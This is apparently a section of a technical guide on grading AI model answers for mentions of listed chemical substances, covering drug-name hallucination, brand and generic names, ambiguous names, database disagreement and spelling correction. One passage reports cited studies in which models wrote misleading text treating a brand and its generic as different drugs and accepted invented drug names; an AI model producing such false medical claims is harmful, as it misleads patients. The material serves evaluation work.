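Before relying on a judge, developers can test it with name-structure pairs they know to be wrong, such as "aspirin" with the structure of 3-acetyloxybenzoic acid, along with some correct pairs. A judge that approves most of the wrong pairs only creates false confidence. If two converters have each produced a structure, software can compare the structures' InChIKeys without a judge.

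### Invented names with real endings

An AI model's answer may contain a drug name that doesn't exist, because the model made it up or garbled a real one. A database search for such a name normally finds nothing, but a language model converting the name to a structure may treat it as real, especially if it ends like a real drug name.

Many generic drug names end in a part that indicates the drug's type. Ampicillin, for example, shares the ending "-cillin" with other penicillin antibiotics. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 655 such name parts from an American Medical Association list and built three sets of words. The first contained real drug names, such as "ampicillin". The second joined invented beginnings to real endings, as in "dimicillin", and the third contained entirely invented words, such as "dimiglimto".

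Ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, answered two kinds of questions about these words. In the multiple-choice questions, they chose what the drug was from four options: the definition that fitted the word's ending, two unrelated definitions, and "non-existent drug". The open questions were about whether the drug was effective for a particular condition, and another language model judged whether each response treated the drug as real.

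On both kinds of questions, the invented names with real endings misled the models more than the nonsense words did. On the multiple-choice questions, larger models chose the definition that fitted the ending more often than small models did. Some models with medical training accepted nearly everything, including the nonsense words. When the researchers asked for reasoning before the answer, the models rejected more of the invented names but also slightly more real drugs.

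The wording of a response gave little sign that the model was guessing. Mo and colleagues checked three models for expressions of doubt in responses that had accepted an invented name with a real ending. Gemini 3 Flash expressed doubt in 1.8% of these responses, and the other two models did so in 27.1% and 33.6%. Explanations were not much more informative. When Qwen2.5, a small open model, had to explain its choices for 70 invented names, it picked the definition that fitted the ending 41 times but mentioned the ending in only 8 of those 41 explanations.

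Models also confused real drugs with similar names in some responses. One model described antazoline, an antihistamine, as if it worked like naphazoline, a decongestant. That model's training text is public, so the researchers could count how often each drug name appeared in it. On the multiple-choice questions, the model relied more on a name's ending when the name was rarer in the training text, although the correlation was weak. This fits the idea that a model relies on patterns when it can recall little about a drug.

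The study covered the uses of drugs, not their structures, but conversion probably has the same weakness. A name's ending can suggest the skeleton that a class of drugs shares, but the model has to fill in the rest. Asked for the structure of "dimicillin", it could return ampicillin, or a plausible penicillin that nobody has ever made. If ampicillin were on the control list, returning it would produce a false positive. If a listed drug has a rare name, the model may return a better-known relative that isn't on the list, which would be a false negative.

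### What a model can read that a parser cannot

Language models can interpret text that parsers and databases cannot, because a model can read the whole answer, while the other methods receive only the name. If an answer recommends "ASA" for a headache, the context makes it clear that this means aspirin. If the next sentence mentions "its sodium salt", a model can work out that this is sodium acetylsalicylate, although the answer never uses that name.

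Models can also handle misspelled names and names in other languages. The missing letter in "2-acetoxybenzoc acid" makes OPSIN fail, but a model can easily guess what the writer meant. The same is true of the French "acide acétylsalicylique". A model may also be able to link a rare trivial name to a structure if it was trained on a textbook or old article containing the name, even if no database lists it. This is useful, but models' recall is least reliable for such rare names.

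A grader can ask the model for a name instead of a structure, then use a parser or a database to get the structure. For example, the model rewrites "its sodium salt" as "sodium acetylsalicylate". The model may still choose the wrong name, but a chemist will notice "salicylate" in place of "acetylsalicylate" much sooner than a misplaced digit in a SMILES string. If the model invents a trivial name, the lookup will usually fail, and someone can then review the unresolved name.

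Sometimes neither a parser nor a database accepts the rewritten name, and the only structure available is the model's. The grader can keep it as one converter's result among several, labelled as a model's suggestion, but shouldn't base a verdict on it alone.

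## Trivial, brand and code names that carry no structure

"Advil" is a correct name for a painkiller with one active ingredient, ibuprofen, but the name doesn't describe ibuprofen's structure. Like most generic, trivial and code names, it has to be looked up. A misspelling such as "Advill" must also be corrected, and an abbreviation such as "ASA" can have a second meaning that must be ruled out.

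A medicine often has several names of this kind. Novartis developed a breast cancer drug under the code BYL719. Its generic name is alpelisib, and Novartis sells it as Piqray, and as Vijoice for a group of rare overgrowth disorders. Only "alpelisib" contains any chemical information, because the ending "-lisib" marks drugs that block a certain family of enzymes.

### How generic names come about

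The World Health Organization (WHO) has published generic drug names, officially called International Nonproprietary Names (INNs), since 1953. WHO's *Guidance on the Use of International Nonproprietary Names (INNs) for Pharmaceutical Substances* (2017) describes the procedure. A manufacturer suggests up to six names and supplies the drug's chemical name, structure and CAS number. WHO's staff check the suggestions against existing names and trademarks, and a panel of experts agrees on one. WHO publishes it as a proposed name and allows four months for objections. If no objection stands, it becomes the recommended name and does not normally change.

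Most generic names combine an invented beginning with a standard stem, usually an ending, that marks a group of related drugs. Beta blockers, for example, end in "-olol". Propranolol and atenolol have similar side chains, but propranolol has two fused rings where atenolol has a single ring with an extra group attached. A chemist who knows the ending could guess the side chain but not the rest. Language models sometimes answer from the ending alone, as Mo and colleagues found with invented drug names.

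Some countries used to shorten chemical names to make generic ones, but too many molecules contain the same parts for this to work well. "Paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" are both shortened chemical names for the same painkiller. WHO uses the first, while the United States and Japan use the second. According to WHO's *Health products policy and standards*, national names now nearly always match the international one. But paracetamol is an exception, and it is one of the world's most common medicines, so a grader needs the national names too.

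Generic names also leave out details that can matter in a list check. WHO usually names only the active part of a substance, and a salt gets an extra word, as in "oxacillin sodium". Some of these extra words are also trivial names, such as "mesilate" for methanesulfonate. Generic names don't routinely show spatial arrangement either. "Ibuprofen" means a mixture of two mirror-image forms, while "remoxipride" means a single form. If a list distinguishes between such forms, the grader has to use the full chemical name in WHO's entry.

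Many new generic names belong to biological substances, such as antibodies, rather than small molecules. WHO's *INN 82nd Executive Summary* (2026) reports 266 new requests, of which 161 were for biological substances. A converter built for small molecules will return nothing for most of these, so the grader should count them separately to avoid inflating the number of unresolved names.

### Brand names and their contents

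WHO asks companies not to derive trademarks from generic names or to use the standard stems in them, because similar names could confuse patients. A brand name that follows this advice doesn't even indicate the drug's class.

Brand names also far outnumber generic ones. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extracted 2,271 generic names and 6,961 brand names from RxNorm, a US drug vocabulary. Other countries have additional brand names. Acetaminophen is Tylenol in the United States but Panadol in Britain and Australia.

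Brand names also change over time. The diabetes drug Rezulin left the US market in 2000, but older papers still use the name, and a language model may have learned it from them. A database that covers only current products may not include it. A company can also keep a name and change the contents. Kaopectate, an American diarrhoea remedy, originally contained kaolin and pectin, later attapulgite, and now bismuth subsalicylate. A brand record therefore needs dates, and it also needs a country because the same name can have different contents in two countries at once.

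Combination products need more than one structure per name. Excedrin, an American headache remedy, contains acetaminophen, aspirin and caffeine. If caffeine were on the control list, a grader that kept only the first structure it found could easily miss it. WHO doesn't give generic names to mixtures, so the brand may be the only short name for a combination. The grader should store all the ingredients and check each one. It should also record that they came from one product, because some drug laws treat certain preparations differently from the pure substance.

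Extracting brand names automatically can introduce errors. Gallifant and colleagues first removed names that were also ordinary words, such as "today" and "perform", which left 4,297 brand names. They then used GPT-4o to check whether each brand's main component was the generic drug paired with it and whether the brand was mainly for human use. This step removed another 1,247 names, or 29%, though some were veterinary products whose ingredients may have been correct. But combination brands paired with a single ingredient were among the most common problems the team's physicians had found, and each such pair could cause a false negative in a grader.

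### How often chatbots give only the brand name

In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) tested how 41 language models answer requests for mental health advice. They wrote each of 19 cases in three versions, as if from a clinician, a caregiver or the patient, and collected 35,055 answers. They searched the answers for three medicines and the best-known brand name of each.

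One of the three was lisdexamfetamine, a controlled stimulant prescribed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and binge-eating disorder. Its best-known brand name is Vyvanse. The last column of the table shows the share of answers that a search for the generic name alone would miss.

| Medicine and user | Answers with either name | Brand name only | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisdexamfetamine, clinicians | 832 | 65 | 7.8% |
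| Lisdexamfetamine, caregivers and patients | 886 | 278 | 31.4% |
| Lisdexamfetamine, all users | 1,718 | 343 | 20.0% |
| Sertraline, all users | 5,974 | 49 | 0.8% |
| Aripiprazole, all users | 2,051 | 8 | 0.4% |

Across all three medicines, the search would miss 400 of 9,743 mentions, or 4.1%, but most of the misses are for lisdexamfetamine, the only controlled substance of the three. In a safety test, a grader that knew only generic names would overlook nearly a third of the answers that mention lisdexamfetamine when the questions were in a patient's voice, and about one in thirteen when they were in a clinician's. The models would therefore look safer with patients than they were.

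Switching to brand names wouldn't help, because 408 of the 1,718 answers gave only the generic name. The grader needs both.

The real miss rate may be higher. Flathers and colleagues searched for exact words and only one brand per medicine, so an answer that used only another brand name or a misspelling is not in the table. They also sent every request in American English from US accounts, and the models might use other brand names for users elsewhere.

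Adding "Vyvanse" to the grader's dictionary solves this case, but a dictionary is hard to complete. Flathers and colleagues built one for their main analysis, with generic names, brand names, aliases and abbreviations. It matched only 40.2% of the 494,328 treatments and other resources that a language model had extracted from the answers. Many of the rest, such as support organisations, were outside the dictionary's intended scope, but some were brand names it lacked. Extraction was much less of a problem, as the model found about 98% of the items that human coders identified, although the coders' software made it easier to confirm an item than to report a missing one.

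### Asking a model what a brand contains

A language model can fill gaps in the dictionary if it can correctly identify what a brand contains. The RABBITS study (Gallifant et al.) tested this ability in models from 2024 and earlier. The larger models matched brand and generic names more than 97% of the time in a multiple-choice test.

The models did worse when they had to use this knowledge in another task. Accuracy fell by about four percentage points on average when brand names replaced the generic drug names in 726 medical exam questions. GPT-4o dropped from 90.4% to 87.4%, and Llama-3-70B, an open model, from 76.6% to 69.7%.

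Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised some of the original questions. Nearly all the test questions from one of the two exam sets overlapped with Dolma, a public collection of training text. Brand names are also much rarer in Dolma, where the median brand name appeared 698 times and the median generic name 136,682 times. Today's models would probably score higher, though rare brand names are likely to remain harder.

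Some of the same researchers later found that models could correctly match a brand name to its generic and still write as if the two were different drugs. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) asked five models for text that treated a brand and its generic equivalent as different drugs, such as an explanation of why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied in all 50 cases. When the prompt allowed them to refuse and told them to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 requests and correctly explained that the drugs were the same. A grader could similarly ask the model what each brand contains before asking whether the answer names a listed substance.

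Names made of ordinary words can also mislead a model by suggesting the wrong ingredients. Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, asked models for the ingredients of 220 traditional Chinese medicines. Models often took ingredients from a product's name, although New Snow Tablets, for example, don't contain snow. Models also often fell back on common herbs. One listed liquorice for 153 of the products, when only 55 contain it.

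The models were no better at checking a list of ingredients. Li and colleagues replaced half the ingredients in half of the lists and asked the models whether each list was correct. Accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. A small general model's accuracy rose to 82% when the researchers gave it relevant entries from the official Chinese pharmacopoeia. The models were small or old by 2026 standards, but the improvement shows how much a reference text can help. Even a correct list may not give the grader a structure, because a herb contains many compounds.

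Newer models still make mistakes with brand names. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on photographs of 200 handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics. The prescriptions usually showed only a brand name, and the models had to supply the active ingredient. When the models invented information about medicines, they mostly gave wrong ingredients for products that were on the prescription, rather than adding products that weren't. Somil and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to gaps in the models' knowledge of drugs, though hard-to-read handwriting may have contributed. Developers who use a model to identify ingredients from brand names should test it on brands from the countries their questions cover.

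### Which other names to accept

Somil and colleagues scored the ingredients against an answer key. For each medicine with a known composition, the key lists the ingredients and the other accepted names for each one. The order of the ingredients doesn't matter. For example, an entry for Excedrin could list "paracetamol" as another name for acetaminophen, and so accept "caffeine, aspirin, paracetamol".

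An accepted name can be a synonym, a different spelling or an abbreviation. It can also refer to a salt, ester or hydrate that delivers the same active substance, or be a broader term that includes the ingredient. A different drug from the same class is not accepted, so atenolol would not count as propranolol. This part of the score excludes products with no definite set of ingredients.

Some of these rules are too loose for checking answers against a control list. If a list covers an acid but not its ester, accepting the ester would cause a false positive. A broader term can also cause one. "Vitamin B12" might be specific enough for a prescription that contains methylcobalamin, but if a list included only methylcobalamin, the grader couldn't tell whether an answer about vitamin B12 meant that form. A grader should store these relationships separately from true synonyms and apply them only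 where the list does.

Keeping the accepted names in the answer key is still a good idea, because it lets anyone see why an answer was marked correct and reproduce the score.

### Names for new substances

A new medicine usually has a laboratory code long before it has a generic name. Researchers may keep using the code afterwards, and they don't always write it the same way. Imatinib, a leukaemia drug, appears in papers as both "STI571" and "STI-571", and it also had an earlier code. Removing spaces and hyphens before the search helps match different spellings of a code, but someone still has to link each code to the structure.

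Official naming takes months. WHO's *INN 81st Executive Summary* (2026), published on 8 January, announced that experts had selected 269 new names, most of them for proposed List 135. WHO's *INN Proposed List 135* (2026) appeared on 19 July and allowed objections until 20 November, more than ten months after the announcement. WHO asks people not to use a proposed name until it becomes a recommended one, so the code may be the main name in use until then.

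The number of new names is also growing. WHO's 2017 guidance put it at about 160 a year, but the two consultations WHO summarised in January and April 2026 selected 544 in total. A frozen copy of a database can therefore go out of date quickly, which matters more if the models under test can search the web for recent names.

New recreational drugs may never get a generic name, because no manufacturer applies for one. Informal names can circulate before chemists have identified the substance, and databases and lists of named substances add it even later. An entry for a whole chemical family may already cover the molecule, so a failed name lookup doesn't show that it is unlisted.

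### Official name lists

WHO's lists can shorten the delay for medicines. Each entry for a chemical substance gives its generic name, systematic name, formula and CAS number. When a new list appears, developers can parse the systematic names and add the resulting structures to the grader's dictionary without waiting for PubChem. They should mark names from a proposed list as provisional, because an objection could still change them.

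WHO also publishes a cumulative list that gives each generic name in Latin, English, French, Spanish, Arabic, Chinese and Russian, along with any national names that differ. Where relevant, entries also refer to the international controls on narcotic and psychotropic drugs. The list helps a grader with answers in several languages, but it doesn't include brand names.

Product labels are a better source for brand names, because European law and many national laws normally require the generic name on the label. Regulators' databases of approved products can therefore supply the brand, its ingredients and the country together, including for combination products.

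Names of recreational drugs have to be looked up in other sources. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime publishes a multilingual dictionary of drugs under international control, and the European Union Drugs Agency collects member states' reports of new substances. If such a source gives a systematic name next to an informal one, a parser can convert the systematic name to a structure.

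## Names that refer to more than one substance

An ambiguous name is a correctly written name that refers to more than one substance. For example, according to the FDA, the active ingredient in the sleep aid brand Sominex was diphenhydramine in the United States and promethazine in the United Kingdom. A database that covers both countries should return both structures, because both are correct.

*An Informatics Approach to Evaluating Combined Chemical Exposures from Consumer Products* calls it homonymy when one name refers to more than one substance, as opposed to synonymy, in which one substance has several names. Homonymy is different from a misspelling, where the writer meant one substance but wrote its name wrongly, and from a database error that attaches a name to the wrong molecule.

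The name of a combination product refers to all of its ingredients together, so it isn't ambiguous. "Excedrin" means acetaminophen, aspirin and caffeine, and an answer that recommends it involves all three. "Sominex" means diphenhydramine or promethazine, so an answer that recommends it normally involves only one of them. A grader that stores each name as a plain list of structures can't distinguish these two cases.

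### Why one name has several meanings

Abbreviations can stand for unrelated compounds. Kim and colleagues found "CLA" in PubChem for both the antibiotic clarithromycin and the leaf pigment chlorophyll a. "NA" was on 7,081 records, where it meant sodium or "not available". They had converted all names to capitals, which erases the difference between "Na" and "NA". A grader should therefore keep the original capitalization of very short names.

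*Consistency, Inconsistency, and Ambiguity of Metabolite Names in Biochemical Databases* (Pham, van Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports that "H" leads to both the hydrogen ion and the amino acid histidine in MetaCyc, a database of metabolism. Similarly, "MS" in hospitals can mean morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate. The abbreviation was still on an official "do not use" list that Wolters Kluwer reproduced in January 2026.

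Names of classes and natural mixtures can have far more candidate structures. Lecithin is a mixture of related fatty molecules, and Pham and colleagues found its name on 921 records in the Human Metabolome Database (HMDB). A writer who mentions lecithin usually doesn't mean a single molecule, so there is no one correct structure to find. A class name is enough for a match if a control list has a family entry that covers the whole class, but if the list includes only some members, the name alone doesn't show whether the substance is one of them.

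Other names leave out spatial arrangement. "Terpineol", a fragrance ingredient, can refer to several stereoisomers. The ambiguity affects the verdict only if the list distinguishes between them.

A name may also refer to both a drug and its salt. Lipitor, a cholesterol medicine, contains atorvastatin calcium, but people also use the brand name for atorvastatin itself. CAS numbers can cause the same confusion. Kim and colleagues found the label "124-07-2 (Parent)" on 25 compound records for salts of octanoic acid, although 124-07-2 identifies the acid itself.

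### Brand names reused in other countries

The FDA published its warning about reused brand names in January 2006. It had compared single-ingredient products sold in the United States with those in 28 other industrialised countries, using data from 2003. It found 18 foreign products, sold under 15 brand names, that had the same brand name as an American medicine but a different active ingredient.

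| Brand name | Active ingredient in the United States | Active ingredient elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Flomax | Tamsulosin, for an enlarged prostate | Morniflumate, an anti-inflammatory (Italy) |
| Norpramin | Desipramine, for depression | Omeprazole, for ulcers (Spain) |
| Rubex | Doxorubicin, for cancer | Vitamin C (Ireland) |
| Urex | Methenamine, for urinary infections | Furosemide, a water pill (Australia) |
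| Dilacor | Diltiazem, for heart conditions | Digoxin (Serbia), verapamil (Brazil) or barnidipine (Argentina) |

The warning describes a patient who ran out of American Dilacor XR while in Serbia. A pharmacist there filled the prescription with digoxin, a different heart drug that requires close monitoring. The patient kept taking it and was hospitalized with life-threatening poisoning.

HealthDay (2006) reported that a consumer group suspected the FDA of publicising the danger to support the government's campaign against imported drugs. Anyone can check the names against product registers, whatever the FDA's motive.

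The FDA's list is a poor dictionary for a grader, though. It leaves out US controlled substances, which a grader needs most. It also concentrates on prescription medicines and mentions Sominex only in a footnote. The FDA said the list was probably incomplete, and products have changed since 2003, so regulators' current registers are a better source.

Knowing the country where a name is used doesn't always show which drug it refers to. FDA's *CPG Sec. 400.500 Identical or Similar Product Names* (1995) notes that companies have sometimes sold different drugs under identical or similar names within the United States.

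### How often databases disagree

In *Ambiguity of non-systematic chemical identifiers within and between small-molecule databases* (2015), Akhondi and three colleagues measured the ambiguity of names in eight chemical databases. They downloaded the data in February 2013 and removed the systematic names, which left brand names, generic names, research codes, CAS numbers and other labels. They counted a name as ambiguous within a database if it appeared in records with different structures.

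The table includes ChemSpider-V, a part of ChemSpider that volunteers and staff had checked.

| Database | Main content | Different names | Ambiguous names |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB | Substances in the human body | 173,455 | 15.2% |
| TTD | Drugs and their biological targets | 100,570 | 4.6% |
| ChEMBL | Drug-like compounds | 26,910 | 3.9% |
| NPC | Approved drugs | 112,717 | 3.1% |
| ChemSpider | General chemistry | 9,691,277 | 2.5% |
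| ChEBI | Compounds of biological interest | 41,023 | 2.0% |
| PubChem | General chemistry | 14,937,728 | 1.3% |
| ChemSpider-V | Checked part of ChemSpider | 842,128 | 0.6% |
| DrugBank | Drugs | 26,759 | 0.1% |

The median was 2.5%. HMDB's high rate came partly from class names, and "triglyceride" alone was attached to about 14,000 compounds.

Akhondi and colleagues then compared the databases in pairs, using only the names each pair shared. They computed a standard InChI for each structure and counted a name as ambiguous if the two databases gave different structures or if either database had several structures for it. Ofloxacin, an antibiotic, was ambiguous because HMDB had two structures for it, one of which matched ChEMBL's.

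Between pairs of databases, the proportion of shared names that were ambiguous ranged from 17.7% for PubChem and ChemSpider to 60.2% for NPC and ChemSpider, with a median of 40.3%. Careful curation didn't prevent disagreement. Very few names were ambiguous within DrugBank or within ChemSpider-V, yet 45.2% of the names they shared were ambiguous.

For some pairs of databases, most of the ambiguous names were already ambiguous within one database. DrugBank and PubChem shared 24,929 names, and 46.8% of them were ambiguous. Most of the ambiguous names (39.4% of all shared names) already had several structures in at least one of the two databases, almost always PubChem. Of the names shared by DrugBank and NPC, 21.9% were ambiguous, but only 2.0% already had several structures in at least one database, so nearly all of the ambiguity appeared when the two were compared.

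Standardisation removed only some of the ambiguity. Akhondi and colleagues tested five changes separately: removing small fragments such as the metal in a salt, ignoring isotopes, ignoring charges, merging tautomers, and ignoring spatial arrangement. Ignoring spatial arrangement helped most. It reduced ambiguity between databases by a median of 13.7 percentage points, but a median of 25.4% of shared names remained ambiguous. Removing fragments reduced ambiguity by a median of 4.9 points, and the other three changes had little effect.

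Within single databases, most of the changes had little effect. None of them reduced HMDB's 15.2%, because the molecules that share a class name really are different.

### What the percentages measure

The study counted each name once, whether it was a familiar brand or an obscure code, so the 40.3% figure doesn't mean that two in five drug names in an AI model's answer are ambiguous. The figure also covers only names shared between databases, which are a small and unusual part of a large database such as PubChem. The 24,929 names PubChem shared with DrugBank were less than 0.2% of its total.

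The study also measured disagreement between structures, whatever its cause. ChEBI and ChEMBL had different structures for floxuridine, a cancer drug, but one of the structures may simply be wrong. Akhondi and colleagues didn't determine which structures were right. The percentages therefore include database errors as well as names with several legitimate meanings. They can also leave out names that really are ambiguous. If two databases both list only the American meaning of "Flomax", the name doesn't count as ambiguous.

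In an earlier study, *Consistency of systematic chemical identifiers within and between small-molecule databases*, Akhondi, Kors and Muresan (2012) checked whether systematic identifiers, such as IUPAC names and SMILES strings, matched the structure in the same record. Depending on the source, 37.2–98.5% did, and the range rose to 84.8–99.9% when the spatial arrangement of atoms was ignored. These are rates of agreement, so they aren't directly comparable with the ambiguity rates for brand and generic names.

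Newer measurements also depend heavily on which names are counted. In Kim and colleagues' PubChem data from 2017, 0.7% of all names had more than one structure, compared with 11.3% of names that appeared on more than one record.

Pham and colleagues examined 11 databases that biologists use to model metabolism, and counted a name as ambiguous if it led to more than one record number. They found that 1.7% of names in HMDB were ambiguous, compared with 15.2% in the 2015 study, and 14.8% in ChEBI, compared with 2.0%. The two studies used different versions of the databases, selected names differently and counted different things, so these differences don't show that one database improved and the other got worse. In a third database, Reactome, "water" had 14 record numbers because the database keeps separate records for water in different parts of a cell, but a grader would convert all 14 to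 the same molecule.

Developers can get a more useful figure by taking the names from a sample of real answers, looking up every meaning of each name, and counting how often the choice of meaning changes the list verdict.

### Using the rest of the answer

Sominex contains promethazine in Britain and diphenhydramine in the United States. Suppose a control list included promethazine but not diphenhydramine. If an answer recommended Sominex to a British reader and the grader chose diphenhydramine, the result would be a false negative. Choosing promethazine for an American reader would produce a false positive. In both cases, the lookup returns a valid structure, so the grader has no error message to record.

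The rest of the answer often shows which meaning is right. Diphenhydramine is C17H21NO, with a molecular weight of about 255, and promethazine is C17H20N2S, with a weight of about 284. If the answer gives the formula or the weight, a program can compare it with both candidates. *A disease-contextualized atlas of proteome-scale molecular influences of natural products* (2026) describes using formulas, CAS numbers and alternative names in a similar way. For one source database, this evidence added 1,330 records to the 30,964 already matched to structures.

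A medicine's use can also help identify the substance. Flomax refers to tamsulosin in an answer that recommends it for an enlarged prostate. But use doesn't distinguish the two versions of Sominex, because both are sleep aids. The country is a better clue here, and the question may mention it. If neither the question nor the answer mentions a country, words such as "paracetamol" are weak evidence of a reader outside the United States.

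Other substances named in the same passage can show what an abbreviation means. For example, "CLA" almost certainly means clarithromycin when it appears alongside amoxicillin and a stomach-acid reducer, but it means chlorophyll a in a description of spinach pigments.

Many writers also define an abbreviation when they first use it. *Reshaping MOFs text mining with a dynamic multi-agents framework* (2025) describes a system that uses GPT-4o to link abbreviations to full names in papers on metal-organic frameworks, a type of porous material. One of its checks confirms that the abbreviation and the full name occur together in the text. A grader can use the same check to catch expansions that the language model has hallucinated.

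Language models are less dependable when the clues are structural. When a name and a structure conflicted, the models Saadi and Wang tested mostly identified the molecule by its name, but they mostly used the structure when asked whether the molecule contained a benzene ring. Software should therefore compare any formula or SMILES string in an answer with the candidates.

A detailed answer can still be ambiguous. Mirror-image forms have the same formula and molecular weight, and writers may use one name for both. The tested model may also have given a wrong formula or mixed up the two products. If an answer describes Sominex from a British pharmacy but gives the formula of diphenhydramine, the clues conflict, and the grader shouldn't just use the first clue it found.

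### Four policies for one name

When context doesn't settle the meaning, the grader needs a policy. Suppose it grades 1,000 answers against the imaginary list. Fifty contain the word "promethazine". Another 100 mention only "Sominex", and in 20 of these the name refers to the British product, so the correct total is 70 answers, or 7%.

The table assumes that diphenhydramine is the more common meaning of Sominex. It also assumes that a human reviewer can tell which drug the name refers to in 90 of the 100 Sominex answers, including 18 of the 20 where it means promethazine.

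| Policy | Answers reported as listed | Result for the 100 Sominex answers |
|---|---|---|
| Take the commonest meaning | 50 (5%) | 20 false negatives |
| Take the most dangerous meaning | 150 (15%) | 80 false positives |
| Keep all candidates | 50 to 150 (5% to 15%) | No verdict on any of them |
| Refer to a person | 68 to 78 (6.8% to 7.8%) | 10 left without a verdict |

Using a name's most common meaning takes little work and gives 20 wrong verdicts in this example, compared with 80 for using the most dangerous meaning, but all 20 are false negatives. It is also unfair to compare models this way if one of them writes for British readers more often than the others. The most common meaning in a database may not be the most common one in the answers.

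Müller's MoleculeResolver uses a version of this policy. It chooses the structure that most services return. If that doesn't settle it, the program checks whether the candidates differ only in how much spatial detail they include and, if so, takes the most detailed one. It then tries OPSIN's structure, and then checks the names stored with each candidate. If all of this fails, it takes the first SMILES string in alphabetical order, which makes the result repeatable but has nothing to do with what the writer meant. The program can issue a warning when this happens, and a grader should turn that option on.

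Taking the most dangerous meaning of a name avoids false negatives as long as the database contains every meaning. This suits a first screening if someone will check each match. It is misleading as a final score, because a model that gives ordinary advice about a harmless product appears to have named a listed substance. Class names make this worse, since every mention of a class would count as a match if one member were listed.

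Keeping all candidates avoids having to choose among them. This gives a range from the first policy's result to the second's, so readers can see how much depends on ambiguous names. cholla_chem's *Name-to-SMILES conversion* describes a Python package that can show which structures each source returned, which is the record required for this policy.

Database builders often set ambiguous names aside instead. The natural-products project kept them on file but left them out of its final registry. ChemEAGLE, the system behind *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature*, ignores a compound label if it refers to two structures in one figure or to three or more in an article. This is sensible for a database, which can do without a few records, but a grader that ignored an ambiguous name would in effect be treating it as not on the list.

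Having a person interpret the name gives the narrowest range in the example, but someone has to read 100 answers. Selective review can reduce this work. In a test of ChemEAGLE, which extracts chemical reactions from published figures, about 18% of results were wrong without review. Checking every result took reviewers about 11 minutes per figure and raised accuracy to 99.4%. Checking only the 35% in which the system was less confident took about 4 minutes per figure and raised accuracy to 96.6%. A grader's reviewers may work faster or slower, and they can't tell which substance a name refers to if the answer contains no clue.

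These policies work best in combination. The grader should first compare every candidate with the list. If all of them match or none do, it can give a verdict without knowing which one the writer meant. For example, every candidate for Lipitor would match if the list included atorvastatin and its salts. If the candidates lead to different verdicts, the grader can look for clues in the question and the answer, then send the cases it can't settle to a person. Any that the person can't settle should stay in the score as a range. If two models' ranges overlap, we can't tell from the test which one names listed substances more often.

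## Misspelled names and near neighbours

A misspelling can easily turn one chemical name into another, because chemists build names from a small stock of similar parts, such as "-ite" and "-ate" or "meth" and "eth". Sodium sulfite, which preserves wine and dried fruit, is one letter away from sodium sulfate, a filler in washing powder. The steroid medicines prednisone and prednisolone differ by two letters. In ordinary English, the real word closest to a misspelling is usually the one the writer meant, but this is less true of chemical names, so correcting a misspelling can also easily produce the name of the wrong substance.

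### Where the errors come from

Many errors are typing mistakes. *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lu, McConeghy and colleagues, 2026) reports misspellings from nursing-home records such as "simethacone" for simethicone, a remedy for intestinal gas, and "Zorfan" for Zofran, an anti-nausea drug.

Scanning produces different errors, because the software that reads a scanned page confuses characters that look alike, such as "1" and "l" or "rn" and "m". Line breaks add stray spaces and hyphens. Sayle and Lowe (2012), in *Advances in Automatic Chemical Spelling Correction*, give the example "lH-ben zimidazole" for "1H-benzimidazole", with a letter in place of the digit and a space in the middle of a word.

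Transliteration can change a name too. Converting the Japanese spelling of ibuprofen back into Roman letters, sound by sound, gives "ibupurofen". British and American spellings such as "oestradiol" and "estradiol" are both correct, so a grader should store them as synonyms. OPSIN already accepts some of these variants.

An AI model can copy a misspelling from the question, a web page or a scanned document, even though it doesn't type or scan its answer.

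### Counting edits

Spelling correctors usually compare two strings by their edit distance. The standard version, the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. A common extension also counts a swap of two neighbouring letters as one edit.

To find the smallest number, a program fills in a grid with one string along the top and the other down the side. Each cell holds the distance between the parts of the two strings up to that point. The program calculates this distance from neighbouring cells it has already filled. The last cell holds the distance between the complete strings.

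| As written | Candidate | Edit needed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| asprin | aspirin | Insert "i" after "p" | 1 |
| prednisolne | prednisolone | Insert "o" after "l" | 1 |
| prednisolne | prednisone | Delete "l" | 1 |

"Asprin" has one obvious correction, but "prednisolne" is one edit away from both prednisolone and prednisone, so edit distance can't be used to choose between them. Many programs would then choose the more common name, which in the United States is prednisone, and this would be the wrong drug if the writer meant prednisolone. The same rule would select prednisolone in Britain, where doctors mostly prescribe that drug.

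If a writer means "prednisolone" but leaves out two letters and writes "prednisone", a spelling corrector won't detect the error because "prednisone" is also a real drug name.

Frequency helps when one candidate is much more likely than the others. *ChemSpider and CaffeineFix*, from NextMove Software, gives the example of "pyrole", which is one edit from both "pyrrole" and "pyrone". The software suggests "pyrrole" because it is more likely. It makes suggestions only when a search of the ChemSpider database finds no match, and the person searching can reject them. If a grader applies corrections automatically, no one has the chance to reject them.

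### Why one threshold does not fit all names

A spelling corrector needs a maximum edit distance, or it would match almost anything. A limit of two edits is reasonable for "2-acetoxybenzoic acid", which has 21 characters and is still recognisable with two of them wrong. But two edits also turn "zinc" into "tin", and a single edit turns "ethanol" into "methanol".

Longer names are also more likely to contain errors. If each character has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 7% for a 7-character name and about 45% for a 60-character name. A fixed limit on spelling differences therefore tends to be too strict for long systematic names and too loose for short trivial ones, so it helps to make the limit depend on length.

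Even in a long name, changing one digit can produce another valid name. For example, "3-acetoxybenzoic acid" is one edit from aspirin's systematic name, "2-acetoxybenzoic acid". A corrector can reasonably change a letter "l" to the digit "1" where only a digit fits, but it shouldn't change one position number to another without other evidence.

CAS numbers are an extreme case. Water's number is 7732-18-5. For the mistyped version 7732-18-8, Sayle and Lowe list nine numbers that are one edit away and have a correct check digit, only one of which is water's.

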